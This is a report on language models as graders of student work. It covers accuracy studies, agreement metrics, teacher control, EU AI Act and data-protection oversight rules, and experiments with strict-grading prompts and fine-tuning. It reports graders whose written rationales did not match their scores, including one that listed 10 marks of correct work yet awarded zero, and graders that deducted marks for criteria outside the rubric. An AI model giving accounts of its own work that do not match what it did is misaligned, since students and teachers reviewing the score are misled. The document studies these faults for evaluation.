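# Teacher control and interpretable scores in grading with language models

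## How does a language model grade student work, and what is left to the teacher?

Automated grading uses software to score student work that a teacher or examiner would otherwise mark by hand. It is well established for essays in two large admissions tests, the Graduate Record Examination and the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Newer tools use large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue any text they are given. An LLM grader takes in a task, a student's answer and a rubric, which lists the criteria for the task and the points or levels for each. It returns a score, usually with written reasons, called the rationale.

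Schools and exam boards usually expect a teacher or examiner to review a model's score before it counts. For the review to be meaningful, the reviewer must be able to change how the model marks, find out why it gave a score, and notice when the score is wrong.

### From answer to score

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, a study at Durham University, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs mark answers to about 1,900 physics questions. One question, worth one mark, was to find the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool 28.0 metres by 8.5 metres and 1.8 metres deep. An older model had answered 4,198,320 newtons, which is the weight of the water alone. The textbook's figure, 28 million newtons, includes the air pressing down on the water, so the answer is wrong and the human markers gave it zero.

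To get a score from an LLM, someone first has to put everything it needs into one piece of text, the prompt. The Durham prompt contains the question, the number of marks available, the student's response and, in some runs, the reference solution. The rubric is just one mark for the right value, though a rubric for an essay might fill a page. The prompt also tells the model to compare the response with the solution, award a whole number of marks up to the maximum, invent no criteria beyond what the solution implies, and credit a different method if it is clearly correct. It ends by asking for a single number in a fixed format that another program can read. The model continues the text with that number.

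Without the reference solution, all five models gave full marks to the swimming-pool answer, which had the right units and a believable size. On 13 questions, including this one, every model gave full marks and the humans gave none. Supplying the solution cut that number to two, but it also made the models more rigid. The number of correct answers that all five marked at zero rose from nine to twelve. Even without the solution, the models were too rigid about an answer that gave the difference between 100 metres and 100 yards as 9.361 yards, where the textbook rounds to 9.4.

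The researchers also gave the models false solutions, with a flipped sign or a value ten times too large. The average error of the five models' pooled score rose from 8% of the available marks to 32%, compared with 13% when the models had no solution. A typing error in a mark scheme could therefore make a whole class lose marks, and each score would look normal.

The Durham prompt didn't ask for a rationale, but many graders ask for one before or after the score. In either case, the same process generates the rationale and the score, and a fluent rationale doesn't prove that the points in it produced the score.

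For older scoring engines, developers pick measurable features of a text, such as its length or range of vocabulary, sometimes more than a thousand of them, and fit a formula that uses them to predict the marks human examiners gave to a training set. An expert can read the formula, and the same answer gets the same score every time. But these engines need a stock of human-marked answers, typically for each new task. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, notes that the country's main school exams almost never pre-test or reuse questions, so that stock rarely exists. Much of the appeal of a general-purpose LLM is that it can start from the mark scheme alone. But not even experts can trace how it arrived at a score, and the mark scheme never becomes part of the model, which only receives it as text along with the answer.

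### Dividing the work

In the most cautious arrangement, the teacher reviews every score the model suggests. Williamson objects that a full review saves no time, and that a person who has already seen the model's score may score closer to it, an effect known as anchoring, or approve it without checking.

Using the model as a second reader avoids anchoring. The teacher and the model mark the work separately, the teacher without seeing any other score, and another person reviews it if their scores differ widely. This improves quality control but saves no labour, since a human still reads everything. Whoever settles the disagreements also has to weigh a human's likely mistakes against a model's, which is an unfamiliar skill.

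A language model starts to save teachers substantial work when answers are routed by its confidence, so that high-confidence scores stand and the other answers go to a teacher. This only works if confidence tracks correctness, which varies greatly with the method and the task. Routing also raises a question of fairness, because two students sitting the same exam can have different kinds of marker and, in practice, slightly different criteria.

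The model can also score every script while people check a sample. The exam board is then solely responsible for showing that the scores are sound. Williamson leaves open whether people should re-mark every script if a checker finds a bad score that nobody can explain. This arrangement is hypothetical for regulated qualifications in England, because Ofqual's rules do not allow AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark.

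How much caution is reasonable depends on what the score is for. A poor comment on a draft wastes some of a student's time, but the teacher can correct it in the next lesson. An exam mark ranks students and decides who progresses, and the student may never learn that it was wrong. Some university teachers have still used language models to grade exams. *AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation* (Hall, 2026), a report that an education software company paid for, describes a New York University course in which an AI voice agent gave 36 students an oral final. Three LLMs graded the transcripts, and so did the professor, Panagiotis Ipeirotis, and a teaching assistant. Ipeirotis reports that the humans mostly agreed with the models.

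Singapore's Ministry of Education built Markly to comment on essays and other extended answers. Geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can use it now, and some secondary schools are piloting it for English, history and social studies. Tushara (2026) reports in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* that Ghazali Abdul Wahab, an English teacher in the pilot, first marked three to five scripts in detail and gave them to Markly as examples of his style. Markly then comments on content and language separately, and teachers edit or reject its suggestions before students see anything. Ghazali's class reached a sixth draft of one assignment about two weeks after finishing the first, a pace he could not have kept up marking by hand. Markly can also give grades, but Ghazali leaves that feature off and grades the final version himself.

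Most teachers have not used AI for grading at all. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 62% of 545 American school teachers had used AI for their work, and 15% of those had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9% of all teachers surveyed. The National Education Union's *State of education* survey of February 2026 found that 7% of teachers in English state schools used AI for marking, although the share among secondary teachers had risen from 6% to 10% in a year. Kenney's *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests* describes a June YouGov poll in which 8% of British teachers who use AI used it for marking.

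One survey's result differs sharply. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports, from polling in late 2025, that 46% of teachers in England who use AI use it for marking. The article calls this use "more limited in depth" and concludes that most AI use lies outside marking, so the figure may include anyone who has tried it once. About 11% of faculty at American universities use AI to grade at some level, but that number comes from an online survey that its organisers, including the Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), describe as non-scientific.

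### Measuring agreement

Claims about a model's accuracy are nearly always based on comparing its scores with reference scores, which are human scores for the same work. The table below shows invented scores from two teachers and a model for eight short answers, each worth up to 3 points. The last column shows the scores from a "grader" that gives every answer a 2 without reading it.

| Answer | Teacher A | Teacher B | Model | Always 2 |
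|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Within one point of A | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MAE against A | – | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| QWK against A | – | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference between two sets of scores for the same answers. The model differs from Teacher A by one point on four of eight answers, so its MAE is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50. Human-human disagreement is the same calculation for two people, and it serves as the baseline for judging the model. Teachers A and B differ by one point on two of the eight answers, so their disagreement is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, half the model's error.

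Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) asks how much better two graders agree than chance would have them agree, and it penalises each gap by its square, so that a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. The formula is

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between two graders' scores on the same answers) ÷ (average squared gap over all pairings of one grader's scores with the other's).

The model and Teacher A differ by one point on four of the eight scores, so their squared gaps average 0.50. Pairing each of A's eight scores with each of the model's eight gives 64 combinations, whose squared gaps average 1.00. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.50 ÷ 1.00 = 0.50, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The column of 2s has a QWK of 0 because its agreement with Teacher A is no better than chance.

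Yet the scores in every column are always within one point of Teacher A's. The scale is so short that a grader could achieve this by always giving a middle score without looking at the work, though the same agreement on a 100-mark scale would be remarkable.

None of these measures directly measures order, so researchers often add a rank correlation. It is 1 when two graders rank the work in the same order, 0 when their rankings are unrelated, and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12 has the right average and spread but ranks the essays in reverse order.

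### How accurate are the graders now?

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the May 2026 report of a Cambridge-led project, is the broadest recent test on real university essays. At three British universities, 125 psychology students volunteered 761 essays that had already been officially marked. The researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 27 prompts each, kept the best prompt for each model, and combined the three scores into one, giving more weight to the more accurate models. British degree marks run from 0 to 100 and are grouped into classes (First, Upper Second and so on), most of them ten marks wide.

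| University | Essays | Same degree class as human | Average gap in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The average gap is the same at Cambridge and Nottingham, but agreement measured by QWK is much weaker at Nottingham, a difference that a single figure would have hidden. OpRaise describes the Cambridge QWK as close to what two human essay markers usually reach, and the other two as below it. If anything, the results slightly overstate how well the models grade, because the researchers used 153 of the essays to choose the prompts and then included those essays in the final results.

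All three models avoided extreme marks. On average, they scored essays with a human mark of 75 several points too low and essays with a human mark of 50 several points too high. The spread of their marks was 47% to 82% of the human spread, depending on the model and the university. Some prompts described the expected distribution of marks and told the model to correct for this tendency, but it persisted. The errors are therefore largest for the best and weakest students, near the lines that separate a First from an Upper Second and a pass from a fail. Deborah Talmi, who leads the project, told the University of Cambridge (2026) that heavy reliance on such models would produce grading that "underestimates brilliance". The models also gave higher marks to longer essays and essays with a wider vocabulary, although these features had almost no bearing on the human marks.

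The models were mostly consistent. When the researchers resubmitted 100 essays over five days, Gemini and Claude gave identical marks at least 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 84% of the time. The models also agreed with one another more than with the human markers. They may share errors, though, and averaging several graders' marks cannot remove an error they share.

The results are much better on short questions with a definite answer. In the Durham study, the five models were given the reference solutions to school and textbook questions, and their marks differed from the human mark by 7% to 11% of the available marks, compared with 5% for an individual human marker. Their rank correlations with the human marks were all above 0.8. On longer university exam questions, without solutions, the error was 20% to 25% and the rank correlations were between 0.6 and 0.7. The answers in both sets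 came from older AI models, and Yeadon and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what real student work would give. The models also did well on scientific plots, mostly because it is easy to see whether a plot has sensible axes, labels and units.

Essays were harder to grade, partly because the human markers disagreed with each other. Five people with experience of the course each marked the same scripts, which each contained five short essays on subjects such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. On average, two markers differed by 6.84 marks out of 100, and the rank correlation between them was 0.054, meaning they barely agreed on which scripts were better. Given the spread of the marks, two markers would differ by about as much if they had drawn their marks at random from the same pool.

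Without guidance, the models marked these essays about 14 points lower than the humans did. (Models do not always mark lower. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covers a paper with the opposite result.) Adding the course's marking guidance changed little. When the researchers then added five sample scripts with their human marks, the error of the pooled model score fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, less than half the gap between two human markers. However, the rank correlation with the human average was only 0.03, which means the models' marks had moved to where human marks usually fall but still did not separate good scripts from poor ones.

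This resembles the column of 2s, but on a longer scale. When five markers disagree at random, their average varies little between scripts, so a grader that gave every script a 66 would probably have missed it by only two or three marks. The low rank correlation doesn't show that the models graded badly either, because the markers barely agreed on an order for them to match. Before testing a model on a task like this, a school would benefit from having two teachers mark the same scripts separately to see whether they agree.

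## What do teachers and the law require of an AI grader?

Teachers who try LLM graders tend to value the written comments more than the scores, and they want to be able to change both. European law requires less and focuses mostly on whether a person can understand a score well enough to reject it.

### What teachers ask for

In *CoGrader*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed six university instructors about how they grade, then built a system to help with project reports. The instructors were happy for a model to suggest criteria, check grammar and formatting, and summarise each report, but they wanted the final say on creativity and other subjective criteria. They also wanted to choose the benchmarks, the examples of strong and weak work they judge the rest against.

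The resulting research system is also called CoGrader, but it is not the product of the company with that name. An instructor uploads the reports and the project requirements, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, suggests criteria. The instructor picks from these, adds others, and decides whether the model can grade each criterion alone or only provide a score for reference. The model then gives every report a score and a comment on each criterion, with excerpts as evidence. The instructor then chooses a good report and a weak one as benchmarks and corrects their scores, and the model regrades the other reports by comparing them with these two.

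Twelve people with experience teaching a master's course in data visualisation, eight of them PhD students, tried the system on five reports from that course. They had 50 minutes to learn the system and grade. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the reliability of the model's first scores at 4.9 on average. Their average rating rose to 6.1 for the scores the model gave after the comparison with the benchmarks. On the reference-only criteria, they changed 64% of the model's scores and comments.

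Chen and colleagues take the 64% as a sign that the instructors stayed in charge. It also suggests that the model's first attempt was often not what the instructors wanted, though the figure covers both scores and comments, so many of the changes may have been rewording. The final scores put the reports in much the same order as the course staff had, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but five reports are very few for such a measure, and participants' grades for one report ranged from C to A−. No comparison group graded the same reports without CoGrader, so the trial can't show that it made grading faster or more consistent. It is also easier to review five reports carefully than 150.

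The best evidence from schools comes from *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which followed 19 teachers in Washington state who used a platform called Colleague AI in their own classes. The teachers gave weekly feedback on the platform during a seven-week pilot, two weeks of which dealt with grading. They set 58 assessments in 33 classrooms, and their students, mostly aged about 13 to 18, handed in 936 pieces of work. The subjects included programming, science, maths, English and Spanish.

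Thirteen of the teachers returned a survey about the results. Of these, 57% found the AI's feedback clear and usable and 42% did not, including 18% who called it incorrect or misleading. With so few teachers, that difference is about two people. Most of those who tried the platform's rubrics could use them after minor changes.

The interviews are more informative because the teachers described what went wrong with the scores. The platform marked some of a marine biology teacher's students out of 20 on an assessment she or he had set at 10 points. An engineering teacher found that the platform took off points for things not in the rubric. An English teacher's students wanted to know why the comments on their work were so positive when their scores were low. In the first two cases the model didn't follow the teacher's settings, and in the third its comments didn't seem to match its score. Tian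 and colleagues did not compare the scores with human marks, so we don't know how common these faults were. The teachers were also volunteers, who may have liked AI more than most teachers do.

Besides accuracy, students cared about who read their work. When a science teacher asked a class whether the AI could grade all their work, every student said no. They wanted the teacher to read what they wrote and notice their jokes. The teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than the teacher's own.

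In 2024, two days of field trips left Steven Swanson, who teaches engineering, with about 450 ungraded assignments. Swanson then built an AI grader that could return a grade and comment to a student before any teacher had looked at them. *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) describes a student who came to talk about an encouraging comment that had made him redo an assignment. The comment was accurate, but Swanson had never seen it. In April 2026 Swanson removed the automatic return. The tool now shows every draft grade and comment on a dashboard, where Swanson edits, rejects or returns them.

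Swanson has a product to defend, and this is a single account, but it includes a useful detail about errors. The tool has sometimes taken off points because a screenshot cut off the edge of a page or the handwriting was too faint. The students complained and got their points back. Swanson finds that they challenge the AI much more readily than they would a teacher.

The requests from these teachers come down to a short list:

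- Edit the criteria. One CoGrader participant wanted to rewrite the model's definition of a criterion after it had misunderstood the instructions, and others wanted to give some criteria more weight.
- Set how strictly the model marks. The engineering teacher in Washington complained of standards beyond the students' current level, and the CoGrader participants liked setting the level with their own benchmarks.
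- Override a score. Several CoGrader participants also wanted to have the model regrade a single criterion or section, with an instruction about what it had missed, and leave everything else alone.
- See the evidence. One participant asked for a link from each comment to the passage it was about.
- Decide what students receive. For Swanson this means approving every comment, while a language teacher in Washington wanted to limit the feedback to a few points because students found it overwhelming.

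Two CoGrader participants also wanted to read a summary of the report before seeing the model's scores, so they could form their own impression first.

### Which graders does the EU AI Act cover?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which under Annex III include those that evaluate learning outcomes at any level of education or vocational training. High-risk systems are legal, but both the provider, usually the company that makes the system, and the deployer, such as a school that uses it, must meet certain requirements.

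The entry in the annex is short, so a lot depends on how regulators interpret it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps students improve as they learn, and classify only systems that contribute to summative assessment as high-risk. The table gives some examples from the Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a web page for people who have to apply the Act.

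| What the system does | Class |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests, quizzes or exams that count towards a final evaluation | High-risk |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that a teacher uses to help decide grades | High-risk |
| Corrects a student's pronunciation, with no effect on grades | Not high-risk |
| Averages grades that a student already has | Exempt |
| Flags unusual patterns in marks that a teacher has already given | Exempt |

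An AI grader stays in the high-risk class even if a human reviews its scores. The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, such as sorting files, but under the draft guidelines a specific recommendation about a case is not preparatory, and a proposed score is such a recommendation.

The risk class depends on the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions and advertising. A product sold for grading exams is therefore high-risk even if a teacher only uses it to comment on students' drafts. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not clearly exclude high-risk uses. If the provider excludes grading and a school sets the chatbot up to grade exams anyway, the school may take on the provider's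 duties, including testing and documentation.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Some of the assessment industry wants lighter regulation. The eAA's *Not all AI in assessment is high risk* calls for proportionate rules, based on evidence from organisations that already run digital assessments.

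### What the Act requires, and from when

Article 13, on transparency, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known limitations and arrangements for human oversight and, "where applicable", any features that help to explain the output. A school can therefore expect to learn how well a grader performs in general, but it is less clear that the article entitles a teacher to know what produced a particular score. A regulator might also accept a fluent rationale that is untrue.

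Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The person in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

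These two articles explicitly cover one of the teachers' requests, overriding a score, and at least partly cover another, seeing the evidence for it. Neither requires a grader to let teachers edit criteria or set the strictness, so a product could comply while giving them no control over how it marks the next script.

Article 26 sets out most of the school's own duties. The school must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system performs, report serious problems, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell students that a high-risk system is helping to decide their grades. One of Swanson's administrators asked for a similar notice in the syllabus. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental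 rights before they first use it.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The school would have to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but not how the model works internally.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the starting date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date covers Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27. Graders already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Providers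 often replace the underlying language model, so much will depend on whether that counts as a significant change.

The July amendments did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the right to an explanation, so formally the right has applied since 2 August 2026. However, they did postpone the article that defines high-risk systems, so it is doubtful that a student could rely on the right before December 2027. Under a weaker duty that already applies, schools that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, although the amendments make clear that they need not guarantee any particular level.

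### Data protection law and exam regulators

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It covers exams, because the Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Failing a final exam would probably be a significant enough effect, but a homework mark probably would not.

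Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract makes necessary, that the law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, a student could ask for a human to step in and could contest the result. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that the educational systems listed in the AI Act may lead to automated decisions of this kind.

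England is outside the EU and has a more direct rule. Ofqual forbids using AI as the sole marker in regulated qualifications, though AI can still help with marking or check human examiners' work. The rule does not apply to teachers marking homework or universities marking their own degrees. In Texas, by contrast, an automated engine scores written answers in the state's school tests, and most of them get no second score from a human. New York City is closer to England. According to Swanson, its guidance for public schools is that AI must not replace educators' decision-making.

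### Is it enough to click “accept”?

Suppose a teacher accepts every proposed exam score without opening the students' work. The teacher has formally made each decision, but it's not obvious that this counts as human oversight.

One can reasonably argue that this satisfies the AI Act. Article 14, which is mainly about design, requires that a person be able to understand, question and override the scores, but it doesn't specify how often anyone should do so. Article 26 adds that the person must be competent and have authority, but it sets no minimum time per script and doesn't require a second marking. Legislators wrote a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. They wrote no such rule for grading, so a teacher who could have changed a score and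 chose not to has arguably exercised oversight.

The opposite reading is based on the word “effectively”. The Act requires effective oversight and warns specifically of automation bias, so it would be odd if a teacher could comply by approving everything unread. The Commission's draft guidelines suggest the same, though in discussing software that checks a teacher's finished marks for anomalies. They describe a proper human review as meaningful and comprehensive, and expect the reviewer to consider what went into the original assessment as well as the software's output.

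Data protection law goes further. European data protection authorities advise that human involvement counts under Article 22 only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, considers all the relevant data, and makes more than a token gesture. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that their part was much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated.

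Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, an exam score that teachers almost always accept could be an automated decision even if a teacher signs it off. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it.

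None of these cases was about grading, and courts cannot yet apply the AI Act duties that start in December 2027. Still, the second reading seems considerably stronger for grades with serious consequences. A school that relied on the first reading would be assuming that courts will protect students less than they protect drivers and borrowers.

How a teacher reviews an answer matters more than the click that approves its score. A teacher who has read the answer, compared it with the rubric and agrees with the score will press the same button as one who has read nothing, and the law does not require anyone to disagree with the model a certain number of times. (Even careful reviewers may miss a model's mistakes, which is a separate problem.) But if a student asks why the answer lost marks, a teacher who has not read it can only repeat the model's rationale. The school will also struggle to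 argue that the review was meaningful if the software's records show that a teacher approved 150 exam scripts in ten minutes, or four seconds each.

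## What happens when a teacher changes the rubric or asks for stricter marking?

Teachers want to edit a grader's criteria and set how strictly it marks. With most LLM graders, they do both by changing the prompt. Controllability is the extent to which such a change alters the scores the teacher meant to alter and no others. At present, a few words in the prompt can lower every mark slightly or make a model give a whole class zero, depending on the model and the exam.

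### Two exams with two human marks per student

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM graders on two practical programming exams at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. The computer vision exam had 570 students and a maximum of 35 marks, and the machine learning exam had 1,038 students and a maximum of about 65. Two people marked each student's work. The usual prompt contained the question, the rubric, a reference solution, the student's code and a list of the marks available for each task.

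The researchers tried 171 combinations of model, prompt and settings on the first exam and 162 on the second. They used seven closed models, which run only on a company's service, and 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Open-weight models appeal to schools because student work can stay on the school's computers.

Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, had the best result on the vision exam. Its marks differed from the average of the two human marks by 1.64 out of 35, while the two humans differed from each other by 2.61. On the machine learning exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 3.40, while the humans differed by 5.13.

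This comparison favours the model. Suppose a script deserves 25 and the two graders give it 23 and 27. They are 4 marks apart, but their errors cancel out in the average. A model that also gives 23 is as wrong as the first grader, yet it is only 2 marks from the average. If all graders make independent errors of similar size, a third human would be about 13% closer to the average of the other two than those two are to each other. (The squared errors add up to 1.5 units for the third human and 2 for the original pair, and √(1.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.87.) On the vision exam, this third human would have an error of about 2.26 and would seem to beat the human standard of 2.61 despite being no more accurate than the other two.

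To correct for this, Habibullah and colleagues treated the model as a third grader. For each student, they calculated

d = ½(|M − A| + |M − B|) − |A − B|,

where M is the model's mark and A and B are the human marks. The average of d over all students should be about 0 for another human of the same quality and below 0 for a more reliable grader.

Six setups had errors below 2.61 in the simple comparison, but only three of them did better than a human grader on the paired test. These were Gemini 3 Flash, with an average of −0.54, and two setups with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other three were statistically indistinguishable from a human. One of them, GPT-5.5 with a lenient instruction, averaged −0.01 on the paired test. Its error in the simple comparison was 2.25, almost exactly what the calculation above predicts for a third human. Claude Opus 5 did worse than a human, largely because its marks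 were more than 3 points too low on average.

A good result on this test means adding the model to the marking team would cause less disagreement than adding another person. It doesn't show that the model's marks are more correct, because the human marks are the only standard available.

### The "strict grader" instruction

The default prompt calls the model "a strict but fair teaching assistant". For the strict version, the researchers replaced this with three sentences:

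- "You are a HARSH teaching assistant."
- An instruction to award the "MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that is incomplete, has bugs or departs from the rubric.
- "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

On the vision exam, this pushed 14 of the 17 open-weight models to an average error of at least 8 marks out of 35. Habibullah and colleagues treat 8 marks, about three times the gap between the human graders, as the limit of usable grading. Three of the models gave nearly every student zero. Larger models were not reliably more accurate, and one of the biggest, GLM-4.5-Air, was off by 21 marks. Most of the open-weight models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

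The researchers then tested the sentences separately on three models. The table shows the average error out of 35. The average human mark was 26, so an error of 26 means the model gave almost everyone zero.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-24B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.5 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| "Harsh" only | 9.4 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| "Harsh" and minimum score | 15.6 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
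| "Harsh" and no partial credit | 12.9 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| All three sentences | 20.3 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

Calling the model harsh had little effect, either by itself or alongside the other two sentences. With those sentences in place, Mistral still gave almost everyone zero when the prompt called it a "FAIR" teaching assistant. The researchers also tried two other strict-sounding instructions that asked for precise use of the rubric but didn't tell the model to withhold credit. Each pushed only 2 of 13 open-weight models past the limit.

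The ban on partial credit was enough to stop two of the three models from grading at all. It contradicts the rubric, which awards part marks for each task. It also depends on the result of running the code, which the models could not check because nobody ran it and the researchers had removed its output from the students' files. Some models seem to have followed the ban when scoring but the rubric when writing the rationale. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave one student zero for a question on which both human graders had given full marks, although its rationale listed 10 marks' worth of correct work.

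Conflicting instructions can't be the whole explanation, though. Deleting the list of marks for each task should have weakened the conflict, but it increased the error in all five models tested. Asking models to mark each line of the rubric separately, with the strict instruction still in place, brought only one of four back within the limit.

### Why the same words helped on the other exam

On the machine learning exam, the strict instruction made ten of the open-weight models worse and improved the other seven. The models that improved had been too generous with the neutral prompt. Qwen3-Coder-30B, for example, had given marks that were 10.4 points too high on average. With the strict instruction, its marks were 1.6 points too low, and its average error fell from 11.1 to 5.6. On the vision exam, its marks were already 2.7 points too low with the neutral prompt, and the strict instruction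 made them 14.9 points too low. A teacher who had tried the instruction only on the machine learning exam could have concluded that it makes this model more accurate in general.

The stronger closed models responded much more mildly. On the vision exam, the instruction lowered the average score by 1.3 to 2.6 marks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, and hardly any student got zero. The researchers also tested three of these models on the machine learning exam, where the average scores changed by similar amounts. Flash-Lite, the cheapest Gemini model, lowered the average score on that exam by almost 14 marks out of 65.

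The stronger models seem to have responded to the instruction by marking a little lower, without applying the ban on partial credit literally. The experiment doesn't establish why. Their developers may have trained them more thoroughly to reconcile conflicting instructions, but outsiders can't inspect that training.

The models' average error mostly rose under the strict instruction, but that is not necessarily a fault. Nobody had asked the human graders to be harsh, so a model that correctly marked more strictly would move away from their marks. A reduction of 2.6 marks might be what a teacher wanted. Someone would have to re-mark the scripts by the stricter standard to find out whether the right students lost marks. But a zero for work that both human graders gave full marks is hard to defend under any reasonable standard.

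### Fine-tuning makes the marks stable, and harder to adjust

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of a particular task. Habibullah and colleagues used a light form called LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. They trained add-ons for five small open-weight models on about 3,900 answers from the two exams, each paired with the average of its two human marks. They then tested the models on work from 322 students that they had kept out of the training data.

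The average error of the five models fell from 5.5 to 1.9 marks on the vision exam and from 8.0 to 3.4 on the machine learning exam. On the paired test, the fine-tuned models were better than a human grader in nine of the ten combinations of model and exam, and statistically level with the human grader in the tenth. The strict instruction had raised the error of the original models by up to 20 marks. With the add-ons, that instruction and its two milder versions each raised the error by at most 0.32 marks. A lenient instruction still made some difference, mainly for one model.

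Add-ons trained on only one of the two exams also reduced the average error on the other, though by less than add-ons trained on the exam being graded. The error fell from 8.0 to 5.4 on one exam and from 5.5 to 3.6 on the other.

If asking for stricter marking barely changes the marks, a teacher can't set the severity that way. The model has learned the standard of one group of graders, and a teacher with a different standard would probably need to supply different examples. Habibullah and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned models would follow an edited rubric.

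*When Rubrics Change* (Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can apply a rubric they weren't trained on. The researchers used 500 American school essays that people had rated for critical thinking under six rubrics, each with five levels. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on some of the rubrics and tested it on the others. On new essays, it chose the same level as the human 40% of the time, up from 37% before fine-tuning. When it had already trained on the same essays under other rubrics, agreement was 47%. GPT-5, without fine-tuning, reached 53%. A small fine-tuned model can therefore apply a new rubric to some extent, but none of these models did so reliably.

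### How much of the score comes from the rubric?

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed parts of the rubric while keeping the instructions the same. Two of the cheaper current models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six combinations of model and effort then graded all the answers.

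With the full rubric, the choice of grader hardly affected the scores. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation, and differences between the graders explained 0.2%. The larger and more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave much the same scores.

Lin then deleted the criteria and levels for 12 of the questions but kept the official answers. This barely changed reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between graders. It was 0.88 with the full rubric and 0.89 with the official answers alone. Without the official answers, it fell to 0.63, and scores rose by 7% of the available marks. Lin did not test the larger models without the official answers, but the smaller ones now stayed closer to their original scores when they put more effort into reasoning. A grader without the official answer has to work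 it out itself, so its own ability matters more.

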